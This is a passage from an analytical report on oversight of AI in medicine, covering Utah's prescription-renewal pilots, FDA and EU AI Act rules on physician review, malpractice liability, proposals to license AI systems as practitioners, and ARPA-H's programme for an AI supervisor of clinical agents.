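Acne is a sensible place to start, because a wrong prescription for a cream usually does little harm. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, lists redness, dryness and peeling as the likely side effects. The app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. The larger risk may be that the patient doesn't have acne, or also has another skin problem that a dermatologist would have noticed. John Whyte of the AMA doubts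 that AI systems working on their own can meet the standards for physicians.

The state also involved the medical board earlier this time. Nolla met with the board before receiving approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. That oversight addresses one of the main objections to Doctronic's results, that the company's own physicians had produced them. As with Doctronic, each prescription will carry a clinician's name, although Wenus acknowledges that no person writes the prescription.

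If a serious injury or system failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This safeguard is useful for known failures, but an error that nobody has noticed won't trigger it.

### The other pilots

Utah approved two more companies in October. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults with stable chronic conditions and screen them for suicidal thoughts. Expect Fitness will use software to assign diagnoses and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, such as incontinence after childbirth. At first, clinicians will review both companies' work in advance, and neither company may reduce that review without written approval. An earlier agreement covers renewals by Legion Health, in what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes as a 12-month test.

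The state also signed agreements with Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, which will test AI tools and report their findings, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Outside evaluators will vet new proposals. The state's slides to the medical board mention about 40 of these and include ideas for permanent rules.

In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, AP reported. But Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report from October, states that a physician still has to approve each one. Doctronic's 12-month term ran out that month, and the office still has to decide whether to extend it, according to its FAQ. All results published so far therefore come from renewals that a physician reviewed first, and there is no evidence yet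 of how patients fare without that review.

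## What regulators and courts ask of the supervising physician

Most medical law assumes that a physician looks at what the software produces. Utah had to suspend its licensing rules before software could renew prescriptions that no physician had read. In the United States, software that lets a physician check its advice can avoid federal device regulation. In the European Union, developers will have to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. If a patient is harmed, a court or medical board may ask how well the physician checked the software's output.

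### Software that is exempt because a physician can check it

FDA generally regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress narrowed this power in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out the agency's current reading of the exemption. Software is not a device if it meets all four of these conditions:

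- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from laboratory instruments or monitors
- it works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline
- it gives recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision
- it enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software

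A developer can sell exempt software without showing FDA that it works. FDA still regulates programs that analyze mammograms, colonoscopies and retinal photographs, because the exemption excludes software that analyzes medical images. Software that advises patients directly is also a device. But a language model that reads a typed history and suggests diagnoses to a physician could qualify for the exemption.

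FDA recommends that developers meet the condition about independent review by identifying the intended users and patients, listing the information the software uses, and describing in plain language how they built and tested the software. The software should also show what is missing from the patient's record. In FDA's example, a program lists treatments for kidney failure and shows the physician which guideline it applies, how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and whether any expected data are missing.

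In another FDA example that fails the condition, a program analyzes a patient's record, including the latest mammogram report, and suggests follow-up. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics but does not adequately disclose which information the program uses, whether the training and test cases were independent, or what most influenced a recommendation. The physician has enough time and training to check the advice but not enough information, so the program remains a device.

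FDA also does not exempt software for critical, urgent decisions, because the professional probably has no time to review the basis for a recommendation, and people under time pressure are more prone to automation bias. Sepsis alarms are therefore devices, as are programs that predict a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against programs that estimate longer-term risk from ordinary clinical data. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), FDA has left open when a decision counts as time-critical. A family doctor with a full waiting room may also have no time to check a recommendation, even if the patient's condition is not urgent.

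The January 2026 revision loosened the rules. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* explains that under the 2022 guidance, exempt software had to offer a list of options and could not produce a risk score. FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate. But part of the physician's job is to judge whether other options are appropriate, and a single recommendation gives her nothing to compare it with. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* adds that FDA also softened its recommendations on how developers describe their methods. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that FDA did not seek public comment first, which it calls unusual for changes of this size. FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

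The exemption depends on what the software enables a physician to do, even if she never does it. FDA suggests that "in some cases" developers may need to test whether users can follow the explanation, but it does not ask how many wrong recommendations those users catch.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) gives reason to doubt that explanations are enough. In the experiment, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were right 73% of the time on their own. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had relied on, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

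The FDA authorised IDx-DR after a clinical trial, which was needed partly because no physician reviews its results. Exempt software needs no such trial because a physician could review its advice. Relying on possible review instead of a trial is reasonable if the physician can compare the advice with a guideline in a minute or two. The case for it is much weaker with a language model, whose stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer. The physicians in Biro's experiment could read each patient's message but still missed two thirds of the errors in the drafted replies.

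### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act treats AI software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside certification, as most diagnostic software does. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As appropriate to the risk, the person in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
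- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop it safely

Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires hospitals and clinics to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The EU rules therefore cover the workplace as well as the product, unlike the US exemption, which covers only the product.

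Article 14 does not require a person to approve every output. A system like IDx-DR could probably comply if someone monitored it and could switch it off. The duty about automation bias is also modest, because a radiologist can know that software is sometimes wrong and still fail to recognise a wrong suggestion.

Medical devices were originally due to comply from August 2027, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the date to 2 August 2028. Systems already on sale by then will generally be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design. The rules may change again, because the European Commission also proposed in December 2025 that medical device law, instead of the Act, should impose such requirements.

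### Who is liable for a missed cancer

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound. She judges a nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may be sued for a delayed diagnosis if the tool was right.

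In a US malpractice case, the patient generally has to prove that the physician owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Courts usually judge breach by what a reasonably competent physician in the same specialty would have done in the circumstances, which the parties normally establish through medical experts. The AI tool's output is evidence, but it does not set the standard. A physician who did not biopsy a nodule has a good defence if competent endocrinologists would also have left it alone, even if an AI tool was right to flag it. If they would have ordered a biopsy, she cannot excuse herself by saying that a different tool had cleared the nodule.

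The standard can change, however. Once most specialists use an accurate program, ignoring it could itself count as a breach. Courts have decided few cases about AI advice, so physicians can't yet tell when this will happen. A missed cancer can also lead to a large claim, while an unnecessary biopsy usually does limited harm and seldom justifies the cost of a lawsuit. A physician who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the program's flag even when she doubts it.

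State medical boards can discipline a physician even if nobody sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents them, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* in April 2024. The document holds physicians ultimately responsible for their use of AI and accountable for any resulting harm. A physician who follows the software's advice should be able to give her reasons, and one who departs from it should document why. Following the advice without a reason may fall short of the standard of care even if the patient does well. The document does not bind individual boards, and Utah takes the opposite position in its agreement with Doctronic.

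A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of its employees, although many US physicians are not employed by the hospitals where they work. A hospital can also be liable for its own negligence, for instance if it buys a sepsis model, never tests it on local patients and leaves it on after nurses report that it is failing.

Developers are harder to hold liable. A patient can claim that the software was defective or that its maker was careless, but US courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Makers of prescription devices can also usually meet their duty to warn by informing the physician, who is then expected to protect the patient. Some sales contracts require the hospital to cover the developer's losses. The maker of IDx-DR, however, accepts liability for its software's diagnoses. New EU rules that apply from December 2026 explicitly treat software as a product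 and do not require an injured patient to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

US provider groups want developers to bear more of this responsibility. In August 2026 FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. The paper asks for views on assessing risk, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards, but does not change policy (FDA, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups urged the agency to make technology companies responsible for safety and performance, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. FDA could require developers to test and monitor more, but physicians could still be sued under the same standard because malpractice is mainly a matter of state law.

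### How mock jurors judge the physician

Because there are few court decisions, researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented cases. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), recruited a representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each read one of four versions of a case in which a physician's treatment decision harmed a patient. The versions differed in whether an AI system had recommended standard or non-standard care and whether the physician had accepted or rejected the advice.

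When the system recommended standard care, participants judged physicians who accepted the advice more leniently than those who rejected it. When it recommended non-standard care, participants did not show similar leniency to physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care. Participants thus gave some weight to whether the physician agreed with the software, whereas the traditional legal test would depend mostly on whether the care was standard.

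Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues studied missed findings in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025). Of their participants, 652 read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and 682 about one who had missed a cancer. The researchers varied only what participants learned about the AI system. The table shows how many thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care:

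| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. The share of people who blamed the radiologist was higher when the AI had found the abnormality than when no AI was used, by 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer. If a hospital buys an AI system as a safeguard, the system's findings can therefore become evidence against a physician who misses what it found.

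Information about the system's error rate made a large difference in the brain bleed case, but the effect in the cancer case could be due to chance. Physicians therefore have a practical reason to want their hospital to measure the software's errors on local patients. A radiologist who can show that half of the flags are false can better explain why she dismissed one.

These participants read a short summary on their own. A real jury would hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and discuss the case, which could weaken or strengthen the effect. Bernstein and colleagues' results show that overruling a correct flag is legally risky. They did not test the opposite mistake, in which a radiologist follows a false alarm and the patient suffers a complication from the biopsy, so their results don't show how the two risks compare.

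### Three criticisms of relying on the physician

The legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that clinicians are often ineffective at checking AI, unavailable to do it, or both. In an interview with Michigan Law, he attributes their poor record to lack of time, automation bias, and, for many physicians, medical training that did not cover AI. In one of his examples, described in The Regulatory Review, software for detecting pneumonia did well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned to recognise features of the original hospital's surroundings. A physician who reads one X-ray at a time would struggle to discover this, just as a physician who answers sepsis alerts can't work out the model's error rate.

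Better training does less to answer Price's point about availability. A clinic without an ophthalmologist may buy software to do part of an ophthalmologist's work. If the law then requires an ophthalmologist to check each result, the clinic still needs the specialist it lacks. Price proposes that FDA and other bodies test some systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts later audit random samples of the systems' work. The IDx-DR trial came close to the first part of this proposal, but FDA required no routine audit afterwards.

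Price wants hospitals to define the role of clinicians who do stay involved. Explaining a result kindly and checking whether it is right are different jobs, and a physician may do the first well without being able to do the second.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors and makes clinicians the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see. Part of this criticism holds under US rules. A physician's ability to review the advice can free the developer from device regulation, and a warning addressed to her can help defend the developer in court. Neither benefit depends on her catching errors. But physicians were responsible for their diagnoses long before AI, and developers can still be sued over defects. The endocrinologist would have had to judge the nodule anyway. The tool adds a recorded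 second opinion that a patient's lawyer can use, as Bernstein's mock jurors did.

In a *JAMA Health Forum* article summarised in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx*, Christopher Myers, a professor at Johns Hopkins, and two co-authors write that AI can place "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". Physicians have to avoid both following wrong advice and rejecting right advice, often without knowing how the software reached its conclusion. Myers and his co-authors also cite research in which people consistently viewed physicians as more liable for bad outcomes than hospitals, AI vendors or regulators.

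Myers and his co-authors suggest that hospitals give the supervising physician checklists, collect data on when the software was right, and let her practise on simulated patients. Simulations would be most useful if they included planted errors, to show her which ones she misses. But if a hospital merely added a checklist to her already full day, the checklist would increase the burden it was meant to relieve.

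### Why keep a physician responsible

Defenders of the present rules can reply that an injured patient needs one identifiable person who is accountable. A patient who gets dangerous advice by portal message should not have to find out whether the fault lay with the language model, the company that built it into the records software, or the clinic that chose the settings. Her physician is identifiable, holds a licence, and can explain what happened.

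This is a good argument for a single point of contact, but that person need not pay for all the harm. A hospital could explain the error and compensate the patient first, then recover the money from the developer if the software was at fault. The patient would still deal with one party, and the physician would answer for her own conduct.

The other reply is that clinicians have information the system lacks. The endocrinologist can move the ultrasound probe, feel the patient's neck and ask about earlier scans. This probably helps explain why clinicians' plans were more practical than AMIE's in the Boston study. It is a strong reason to let physicians add information and change the plan, but a weaker reason to have them approve work when they have no more information than the software, as with Doctronic's renewals, where the reviewer sees mostly what the software has collected.

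### Five conditions for real oversight

A physician's review can protect patients only if she has:

- information, including facts that the software did not select for her
- time to examine the case
- competence to do the task herself, or at least to recognise a bad result
- independence, meaning that she can form her own view and loses nothing by disagreeing
- power to stop the software's decision before it causes harm

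The US exemption and the EU AI Act cover these conditions unevenly:

| | US decision-support exemption | EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Data sources, test results and missing data | Capabilities, limits and help in interpreting output |
| Time | Excludes urgent decisions, but sets no minimum for others | No minimum |
| Competence | Assumes a trained professional | Hospital must assign competent, trained people |
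| Independence | Software must not lead her to rely primarily on it | Awareness of automation bias |
| Power to stop | Software may not replace her judgement | Ability to override and stop |

Both sets of rules are clearest about the physician's power to reject the AI's advice. This is also the easiest condition to verify, because an inspector can see whether a screen has an override button. But physicians in most of the experiments could already reject the advice, and they failed because they did not notice that it was wrong.

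The largest gap in these rules concerns the time physicians have for review. Neither the exemption nor the AI Act limits how many AI outputs one physician may approve, although US rules cap workloads for cervical smears and anaesthesia. California's SB 1120, on insurance denials, and AB 3030, on messages to patients, set no minimum review time. A regulator could set a workload limit for each type of task, based on how long careful reviewers take and how many planted errors they find at different speeds.

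Independence is harder to require by law, but a clinic can protect some of it. The endocrinologist could record her own assessment before the tool displays its result. A hospital could also drop any rule that requires extra paperwork only when she disagrees with the software, since such a rule makes agreeing easier, especially at the end of a long day. The medical boards sensibly expect her to give reasons whether she agrees or disagrees.

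Physicians also get less information about the software than one would expect from the rules. FDA recommends that makers of exempt software describe their data so that physicians can judge whether it represents their patients. But Price notes that fewer than 5% of the AI systems FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data. Since most companies left this out even when FDA examined their products, physicians cannot assume that makers of exempt software, which FDA does not examine, will disclose it.

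### After an error

There is little evidence on how well hospitals explain an AI system's error to the patient or provide a remedy. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports on software that collects information, gives advice or carries out tasks related to nursing. The review found no study that compared ways of assigning accountability, and none that evaluated how an organisation responded to an AI error or compensated the patient.

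Four of the reports covered systems that dealt with patients or collected their histories in real care, and in all four a nurse or physician kept the authority to decide. In one trial with 2,164 patients, a chatbot answered questions at outpatient reception and called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty in an answer. It did not call a nurse for six of the 40 answers that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful, and the trial did not record what happened to those patients. In another project, software made 1,606 telephone calls to prepare patients for procedures. A registered nurse had to review and sign off every call, so someone was accountable for each one, but the study had no comparison group and could not show whether her review made patients safer.

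The review covers only work connected with nursing, so it may leave out studies of physicians. Still, nurses and physicians often work under the same hospital's incident procedures. El Arab and colleagues warn that having a professional at the end of a workflow does not prove that the professional's check was informed, timely or independent.

A hospital could begin to fill the gap with its own records. Over a year, it could note who discovered each reported error involving AI, how long the correction took, whether anyone told the patient, and who paid for the harm. It could also ask the patients whether they knew whom to call.

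## Proposals to license AI systems as practitioners

Physicians need a state licence to treat patients, and the state can revoke it if it finds them dangerous. Several physicians, lawyers and policy groups want a similar system for AI. A licence would require tests before the software treated anyone, limit what it may do, and give a public body the power to stop it. The proposals differ mainly on who would issue the licence and who would be accountable when licensed software injures a patient.

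### What nurse practitioner rules offer

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, base their model on the regulation of nurse practitioners, which states have generally loosened as evidence of the profession's safety accumulated. A systematic review they cite concluded that independent practice improved access to care, particularly in rural areas, without lowering quality. They expect similar benefits from autonomous software but want physicians to oversee much of it at first.

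They consider FDA's usual monitoring of devices too weak for this purpose. The agency estimates that only 0.5% of incidents involving medical devices are reported, and patients who use autonomous software cannot judge its performance as well as a physician could. Morrell and colleagues would therefore keep FDA's review and add one of three levels of oversight, each based on one state's rules:

| State whose rules they adapt | Level for an AI system | What the physician does |
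|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Independent | No oversight |
| Arkansas | Collaborative | Reviews as much as a written protocol requires |
| Florida | Supervisory | Reviews every decision before it takes effect |

For example, a clinic might use software that diagnoses ear infections and prescribes antibiotics. At the collaborative level, the physician might review every tenth prescription and all prescriptions for children. At the supervisory level, she would review everything. The protocol would also list the functions the clinic had switched on. The physician would have to work at the clinic, practise in the relevant specialty and be trained to oversee the product. If problems arose, a regulator such as the state medical board could revoke the protocol and, if necessary, the physician's authority to supervise AI.

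The FDA would choose the level of supervision based on the product's risk, its supporting evidence, and how well its data represent the intended patients. For instance, software for critical conditions could always require full supervision.

Morrell and colleagues found no counterpart in nursing rules for software that keeps learning after approval. They propose that the FDA review such software again if it changes in a way the manufacturer had not announced and acquires a new use. They leave open how courts would divide liability. They count it as a benefit that software can treat many patients at once, while a nurse practitioner treats one at a time.

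The volume of prescriptions that software can write is a difficulty for proposals to license AI systems as practitioners. If a nurse practitioner writes 20 prescriptions a day, a physician who checks every tenth one reads two. If software writes 2,000, she reads 200, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. She could instead read a random sample of 200 however many the software wrote. That would estimate the error rate about equally well for 2,000 prescriptions or 200,000, but 99.9% of the larger group would go unreviewed.

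The specialty rule also limits how much access would improve, because a clinic without the relevant specialist could use the software only if the FDA had approved it to operate independently.

### Board examinations and a residency for software

Carmel Shachar, one of the three, later helped to extend the idea to a full licence. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, note that FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools, mostly for narrow tasks. A language model fits this system poorly. One company may build it, another may adapt it for clinics and a third may add a plug-in, and no regulator clearly holds any of them accountable for the result. A table published by Penn LDI sets out the career that Bressman and colleagues propose for such a system:

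- It passes "AI national board examinations" for each competence it claims.
- It completes a "residency", a supervised pilot in a nationally accredited health system.
- It receives a scope of practice, which specifies its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy.
- Each hospital decides which of those functions to allow locally, and can withdraw them.
- Every year it takes updated tests, and a board reviews its clinical results.
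- The board investigates complaints. It can demand a software patch, put the system on probation, or suspend or revoke its licence.

The board would also publish a list of disciplined systems and the corrections it had ordered. Hospitals now have no such register for sepsis models.

Bressman and colleagues prefer a new federal licensing board, but existing bodies could share the work. The FDA could assess systems before they reach the market, so developers would not have to apply to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

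The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for a system that has a restricted licence or performs a high-risk function. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk work. The rule bases liability on control, since a supervised system acts only with a clinician's involvement. But it makes the clinician liable for errors when the software is least proven and the tasks are most dangerous, although the developer is usually better able to correct the software. The experiments with planted errors also suggest that the clinician would miss many of the software's mistakes. Bressman and colleagues could reduce this problem by making the developer share liability from the start.

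### A clinic that has lost its physicians

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel published a stricter version in JAMA in April 2026. In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman applied it to a federally funded rural clinic that has lost most or all of its physicians. Before the clinic could use an AI system for primary care, the system would have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialty examination. This is stricter than the requirement for physicians, many of whom pass with scores below the median.

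Clinicians would then supervise the system in the clinic and review its cases until it had treated a set number of patients adequately. After that, it would receive a licence for that setting, renewable every one or two years. The licence might let it take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician.

Suppose a woman with a persistent cough lives two hours from the nearest physician. Today she waits several weeks for an appointment. Under the plan, the AI system would take her full history online. If she needed only advice, the visit might end there. If she needed an antibiotic, a clinician would have to prescribe it, and if she were coughing blood, the system would have to hand her case to a human.

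The clinic would therefore still depend on clinicians, but on far fewer. If it had 30 such visits a day and 12 ended in a prescription, a physician elsewhere could review those 12 in an hour, at five minutes each, and cover eight such clinics in a working day. During the trial period, reviewing all 30 cases at ten minutes each would take five hours a day, and the clinic has hardly any physicians to do it. The accredited centres in Bressman's plan have more staff, but a system that did well with their patients might do worse with the clinic's.

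Bergman argues that only AI systems that work with little or no supervision could close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because each existing clinician can do only a limited amount of work, even with AI's help. In his example, however, every prescription still needs a clinician. A later licence could widen the system's scope, but the clinic would first need evidence that the system prescribed safely.

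Under the proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the federal health department, funded by developers' fees. The office would set standards with help from ACGME, the Joint Commission and the specialty boards. Its certificates would bind the states, but the states would keep control over supervision, scope of practice and enforcement. Bergman wants a statute because an executive order alone cannot override state law.

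### The model state bills

Others would rather have the states issue licences. The Cicero Institute, a Texas think tank, wrote a bill that any state could adopt. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together mostly conservative legislators and businesses, has posted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, with almost identical definitions, licence classes and voting rules. The draft came from a legislative member. According to ALEC's page, such drafts become official policy only after its task force and board approve them.

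Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), published in August, gives the licence to the company that operates the software. Class A covers services that do not rely on FDA clearance, Class B covers products that FDA has cleared or approved, and Class C covers therapy, coaching and monitoring without diagnosis. Each licence also has a level of autonomy:

| Level | What the software does | Licence |
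|---|---|---|
| L0 | Informs, or advises on conditions that are not critical or urgent | Voluntary |
| L1 | Advises on critical or urgent conditions in a way that replaces a clinician's judgement | Required |
| L2 | Acts while a licensed clinician supervises and can intervene | Required, except for preventive care without orders |
| L3 | Acts without human supervision of each case | Required |

IDx-DR would automatically qualify for Class B at L3. A sepsis alert would probably need no licence, because a physician decides what to do about it. Systems at L2 and L3 could prescribe within their approved scope, except for controlled substances.

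A new licence would be provisional for two years, unless the company qualified for a full one sooner. To qualify, the company would have to show that its software performed at least as well as a competent human in the same field. During the provisional period, the state's licensing director could cap the number of patients or require physicians to review a set number of cases. The caps would not apply to consenting patients whom a physician certified as having a great need, such as those with several chronic diseases or no timely access to a clinician. These patients have the most to gain from a new service, but an error would also harm many of them the most.

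Regulators would later find it harder to tighten the rules than to loosen them. A general rule that materially restricted what licensed software may do would need a two-thirds vote, or six votes, from a nine-member advisory board, while a rule that loosened control would not. The governor appoints four clinicians, one member of the public, and four people with expertise in fields such as technology, ethics or administration. If those last four voted together, they could block a restriction that all the clinicians and the public member supported. To impose a restriction, the director would also have to show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

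The institute defends the two-thirds requirement as protection against professions that want to keep out competitors. Such professions exist, and physicians long opposed letting nurse practitioners work independently, partly for safety and perhaps partly to protect their income. But the bill has no equivalent protection against companies that want weaker rules. Requiring good evidence both to tighten and to loosen the rules would be more balanced.

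The company would owe patients the same standard of care as a human clinician and would need malpractice insurance. The bill's example is $3 million a year in total, which is $750 of cover per visit for a physician with 4,000 visits a year but $3 for software with a million. The August version sensibly requires coverage to take account of the number of patients; *The AI Medical Services Act*, an earlier text from the Cicero Institute, did not. Each company with an L2 or L3 licence would also appoint a physician as medical director, but the title alone would not make that physician liable for what the software does.

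Two provisions weaken this accountability. First, the state would cap damages for pain and suffering during the provisional period unless the company had been grossly negligent or worse. Second, companies would have to keep a copy of every version of their software for two years so that investigators could replay a decision, but the August version exempts outside components that the company cannot access, such as general-purpose language models. In many products, that component would make the decision. The earlier version had no such exemption, but a company could hardly have complied if its supplier refused to hand over the model.

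### Bills in Congress and ideas in Utah

State licensing leaves federal law in place, as Utah's pilots show. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would change part of that law by allowing AI systems to prescribe without human sign-off. The software would need both the state's permission and FDA's authorisation, so a Class A licence alone would not be enough. Bressman and colleagues, who favour licences, write that independent practice "may still be a stretch".

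Utah is considering what should follow its temporary agreements. In slides for its medical licensing board, the State of Utah lists four models:

- collaborative practice, in which the AI system works under a physician's oversight
- physician licensure, with training that FDA evaluates, a "digital residency" that the state monitors, and continuing enforcement
- a clinical trial framework, based on evidence from monitored trials
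- lifecycle management, which tracks harm, bias and declining performance for as long as the software is in use

The state calls these approaches hypotheses and has asked the board to help assess them. They could work together. A trial could establish whether a system is safe enough to start, a collaborative agreement could name its supervisor, and lifecycle management could show whether it was getting worse. Physician licensure already combines parts of the other three.

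### ADVOCATE: one AI system supervises another

All these plans rely on people to review the software's cases, at least at first. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US federal agency, is paying researchers to find an alternative through its ADVOCATE programme, which focuses on patients who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. Nearly half of US counties have no cardiologist. ARPA-H acknowledges in *ADVOCATE* that there is not yet a clear way to ensure that clinical AI agents work safely at scale.

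ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) describes a programme that will develop two AI systems. A physician will prescribe the clinical system to a patient, and it will answer questions, follow data from wearable devices and adjust medicines. A separate supervisory system will monitor it continuously, estimate the risk, urgency, accuracy and uncertainty of each proposed action, and either let the action proceed or send it to a clinician. If the clinical system's reasoning deteriorates, the supervisory system can switch it to a safe mode. ARPA-H's stated aim is to "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve outputs before they take effect.

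Three companies, Atman Health, Tempus AI and Updoc, are building competing clinical systems. According to ARPA-H, Stanford University is building the supervisor, which has three stages. A filter looks for unusual cases, fixed rules screen the actions, and an AI agent then investigates and gives reasons for its verdict on each claim. The budget is $62.7 million. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* reports that Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who runs the programme, expects the supervisor to be the harder part.

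A supervising program can read every output without tiring, so it could do the reviewing that humans don't have time for. Safety then depends on what it misses. ARPA-H wants the clinical system's serious error rate below 3% by the end of the second year. Suppose the clinical system makes 10,000 decisions and 300 contain serious errors. If the supervising program stops 80% of those errors and 5% of the sound decisions, it sends clinicians 725 cases, about a third of them real errors, and lets 60 serious errors reach patients.

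If the supervisor and the system it watches tend to fail on the same cases, more errors will reach patients. If the supervisor stopped only half of the errors, 150 would reach them. ARPA-H has told all teams to build on existing AI models instead of training new ones, so the two systems may share some weaknesses. Stanford's fixed rules may help because they do not depend on a language model's judgement.

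During the programme, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate both the clinical system and its AI supervisor. The clinical system needs FDA authorisation as a device, and the supervisor must qualify with FDA as a tool for assessing devices. In the last phase, health systems including Duke University and Kaiser Permanente will randomly assign patients to the clinical system or to usual care and compare hospital admissions, deaths and other outcomes, which is a more demanding test than most AI systems in medicine have faced.

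Once the programme ends, each hospital will need a check of its own. Clinicians could read a random sample of the decisions the supervisor let through, but in the first example they would find only about three serious errors in 500. Planting errors would be more efficient. With 200 planted errors, a hospital could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about six percentage points. It should plant them in a copy of the system that cannot affect patients, and use new ones each time, since a developer could otherwise tune the supervisor to pass the test. Warraich would like the supervisor's code to be open, which would let outsiders run such tests too.

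### Where software is unlike a licensed physician

A medical graduate who passes her examinations has also spent years on hospital wards, where supervisors watched her work with patients. Software can pass the same examinations without that experience, and like IDx-DR it may do worse in a clinic than in testing. Supporters of licensing reply that the examination is only the first step, and both Bressman's and Bergman's plans require supervised work with real patients. This is a good answer if the supervised period is long enough. To rule out a serious error rate above one in 1,000, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 cases and find no serious errors, and they would have to be able to recognise any that occurred.

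An update can change an AI system overnight, whereas physicians change slowly. Under an annual test, a system that got worse the day after its examination could treat patients for nearly a year before the next one. Morrell and colleagues propose that the FDA reconsider the level of oversight only if an unannounced change also gives the software a new use, so an update that made it worse at its existing use might not prompt a review. But software, unlike a person, can complete a long examination in an evening, so a board could require each updated version to pass one before release. For this to work, the company would have to know when its supplier changed the underlying model, and the board would have to keep the questions secret.

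An error in software can also reach more patients than the same error by one physician. Suppose a physician mishandles a drug combination that occurs in one of every 1,000 visits. If she has 4,000 visits a year, she endangers four patients. Software with the same fault and a million visits a year endangers 1,000. But the software's fault is easier to find, because all 1,000 cases are in one company's records, and a single correction can remove it everywhere. Bergman's licences for particular settings would slow the spread of such faults, because each new clinic would have to test the system before relying on it.

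Suspending an AI system would be harder than suspending a physician, whose patients can usually see a colleague. If a licensing body suspended software that hundreds of rural clinics relied on, many patients might have nobody else to see, and the body would be under pressure to leave a faulty system running. The Cicero Institute's bill requires companies to plan for a shutdown and transfer patients' data within 72 hours, but those patients would still need a clinician. A licensing body could require each clinic to arrange backup from human clinicians before it opened, or it could restrict only the faulty function.

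Finally, software has no livelihood to lose, so any penalty has to fall on the company. The Cicero Institute's bill penalizes the company directly, and its background checks on major owners would make it harder for the same people to return under a new name. But a company may treat a small fine as a cost of business. Revoking its licence would be a stronger penalty, if the regulator were willing to do it.

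### The case for regulating devices

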